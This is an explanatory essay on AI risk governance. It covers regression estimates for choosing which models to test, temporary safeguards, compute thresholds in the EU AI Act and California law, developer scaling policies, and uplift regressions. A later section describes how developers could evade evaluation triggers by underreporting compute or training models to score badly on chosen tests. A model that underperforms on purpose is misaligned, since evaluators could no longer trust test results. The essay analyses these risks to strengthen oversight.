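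Testing is the cheapest option when p is between 1.6% and 24%. Every model in the earlier table falls in that range, so the developer would run a cheap test whether the estimate is 5% or 13%. If the test costs five times as much, as a trial with human participants might, the range narrows to between 8% and 14%. The developer would then test the last model in the table but not the first.

Evaluators who can't test every model need only a rough ranking to decide which to test. Suppose they can test 20 models from a new batch of 60 that resembles the invented record, with 20 models each at an ECI of 120, 135 and 150. The fitted curve predicts about six dangerous models in the batch. The 20 highest-scoring models would include about five of them, while 20 chosen at random would include about two.

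Evaluators should still use a few tests on models with low estimates. Moving two of the 20 tests from the top group to the middle one would reduce the number of dangerous models found by less than half a model on average. Evaluators might discover a specialised model that the index rates as ordinary, and they would get data from a part of the range that they otherwise never check.

Deciding which models to test is probably the best use of the regression. An estimate that is too high leads to one unnecessary test, and the result then corrects it. Estimates that are too low do more damage because they can leave a dangerous model untested, but testing some models at random gives some chance of discovering the pattern behind these errors.

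### Safeguards while results are pending

To decide on temporary safeguards, a developer needs a probability from the regression, not just a ranking, because it has to compare that probability with 1/(1 + R). R can also differ from its value for a permanent restriction. Suppose R is 9 for a year's restriction, and test results will arrive in a month. A false alarm now does about a twelfth as much harm. If a month of unrestricted access also does a twelfth of the harm, R is still 9. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a missed danger does as much harm as before. R becomes 108, and the threshold drops from 10% to 0.9%.

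An uncertain estimate can reasonably support a temporary safeguard, since a mistake lasts only until the test results arrive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly supports letting high training compute trigger precautions, provided that developers can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

Anthropic took a precaution of this kind in early 2026. Signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and the company was concerned that the model might damage internal systems. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before using a model widely inside the company.

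Developers can also keep safeguards wider than the known danger requires. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cyber filters because the model was more capable. It accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests, a drawback that it can measure by counting them.

### Why a low estimate is a poor reason to skip a test

The regression is hardest to defend as a replacement for testing, because no later result will reveal a mistake. It can be reasonable when the model closely resembles ones already tested. Heim and Koessler think developers need not repeat capability evaluations for every minor variation on a model they have already evaluated, but should repeat them periodically and run them for new model families. An estimate for such a variation is based on direct tests of closely related models, although heavy post-training can still make the variation considerably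 more dangerous.

Outside the observed range, a low estimate mostly reflects the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. The model with a standard deviation of 2 has a 13% chance of being dangerous. If the test with 70% sensitivity is negative, that chance falls to about 4%, slightly below the 5% for the model that closely resembles tested ones, so the test lowers the estimate roughly as much as a large amount of nearby data would have.

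Skipping tests also makes later estimates less reliable. If a developer leaves a new kind of model untested because its estimated probability of danger was low, there will still be no test results for models of that kind. The next model will differ even more from those that have been tested, yet its estimate may be just as low.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators already use training compute as a first filter. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The provider can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. California's SB 53,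 as enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using compute at this stage. A developer can estimate it before training begins, early enough to secure the model against theft during the training run. Cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model or its data. Using compute also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. By their 2024 estimate, renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

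They argue against relying on compute alone because it is a very crude proxy for risk, since it predicts capabilities imperfectly and capabilities predict risk imperfectly. They therefore want capability evaluations, rather than compute, to determine which safeguards a model finally needs. Compute would then be used to choose what to test, which is also the use for which the regression is most dependable.

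A filter on compute can miss capable models. Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with less than half the compute of the EU threshold, yet it had a longer time horizon than OpenAI's o1. As algorithms improve, more such models will fall below the threshold.

That is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Evaluators may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper chips let more small developers exceed it. They mention a moving threshold as one option, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. It would rise as the largest models grew, but a model could then drop out of scope without becoming any less dangerous.

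A single compute threshold also doesn't suit every kind of model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this lower threshold. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and there was little evidence on how the tools' abilities grow with compute. A regression has the same problem in a domain where nobody has estimated the slope.

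### A developer's own triggers

Some developers have tied new evaluations to effective compute, the training compute a model would have needed to reach its performance without better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky domains showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither condition was met, the policy called for no further testing.

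With the slope of 0.79 from the MMLU-Pro study, a fourfold increase in compute adds about 0.5 to the logit, which raises a 5% probability to 8%. A danger evaluation could have a steeper slope, but the gap between full assessments was fairly small. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

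The first version of the policy was more ambitious and called for evaluations that left a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic has since come to rely more on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. The policy also requires a report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months, which limits how long a wrong judgement can go unexamined.

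Anthropic instead uses its capability index to help detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. A doubling of the rate of progress can cross the policy's threshold for that danger if automation plausibly caused much of it. The speed-up measured for Mythos Preview depended heavily on where analysts placed the break in the trend, so an automatic trigger at a twofold speed-up would have fired for some placements and not for others. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

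### Predicting uplift before running a trial

In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed an uplift regression that would trigger a full human trial whenever its prediction passed a preset limit. It predicts the uplift ratio, U, which is how well people do on a harmful task with AI help divided by how well they do without it. They suggest different benchmarks for each danger, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks.

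They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a trial should be able to detect, but they don't set a limit. Suppose a developer uses 5 as its limit, and the regression predicts 2.5 with errors that are typically a factor of 1.5. The chance that the true ratio is above 5 is then about 4%. If errors are typically a factor of 2, the chance is 16%. A developer that compared only the central prediction with the limit would run no trial in either case, so it should decide whether to run one based on the chance that the true ratio is above the limit.

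Such a regression would have very little data to fit. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine usable ratios, from five studies, all on tasks related to biological weapons. They range from 0.94 to 2.5, so the regression would have to extrapolate to reach 5. The outcomes are also noisy. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, then 1.5 for the same model in a later study of a task with the same description. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 in that later study was 1.7, so the difference between studies of the same model (0.6) was larger than the difference between two generations of model in the same study (0.2).

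The ratio U is infinite when people can't do the task at all without help. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat this as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny, but a linear regression can't use an infinite outcome. An analyst could instead model the success rates with and without AI separately on the logit scale and compare the two predictions.

For now, the surrogate could help decide which new versions to test in a trial. It can't justify dropping trials altogether, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't propose that.

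### When developers can move the number

Once a covariate triggers obligations, developers have a reason to change it without making the model less dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to manipulate this way, because a developer using the same algorithms can't cut it without making the model weaker. But they cite estimates that post-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and use post-training to match the performance of one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

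Counting post-training compute towards the total, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Heim and Koessler preferred to leave fine-tuning out because, by their estimate, it usually takes around 1% as much compute as the main training run and would hardly change the total. But they wrote before the first reasoning models. If developers now spend a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, leaving it out would create an easy loophole. Distillation is another, unless the rules count the teacher model's compute.

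Developers normally have an incentive to exaggerate benchmark scores because customers read them, but a trigger based on scores gives developers a reason to score low. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could train models to do badly on chosen tests or select which evaluations to run. The commercial reward for high scores should discourage this on well-known general benchmarks. Few customers look at specialised cyber tests, so a developer would lose less by scoring badly on those or not publishing the results.

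Developers also have some control over release dates. They can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or present a major advance as a minor update. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses the first problem by requiring a risk analysis of some internal models within 30 days of the company judging them significantly riskier than those it has already analysed.

Small changes to an estimate matter most near a threshold. With a slope of 0.79, reporting half the true compute lowers an estimate of 11% to 9%, which avoids a precaution set at 10%. If many developers do this, unusually many models will have estimates just below 10%, and these models will be more dangerous than older ones with the same reported compute. A regression fitted to the older models will underestimate the probability that the new ones are dangerous.

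Regulators can reduce the damage from evasion by using covariates only to add obligations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* recommends for compute. Randomly testing models below the threshold would make evasion riskier. Cloud providers can check compute, and outside evaluators can run the benchmarks. Effective compute is harder to verify because an outsider may need proprietary details to calculate it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.
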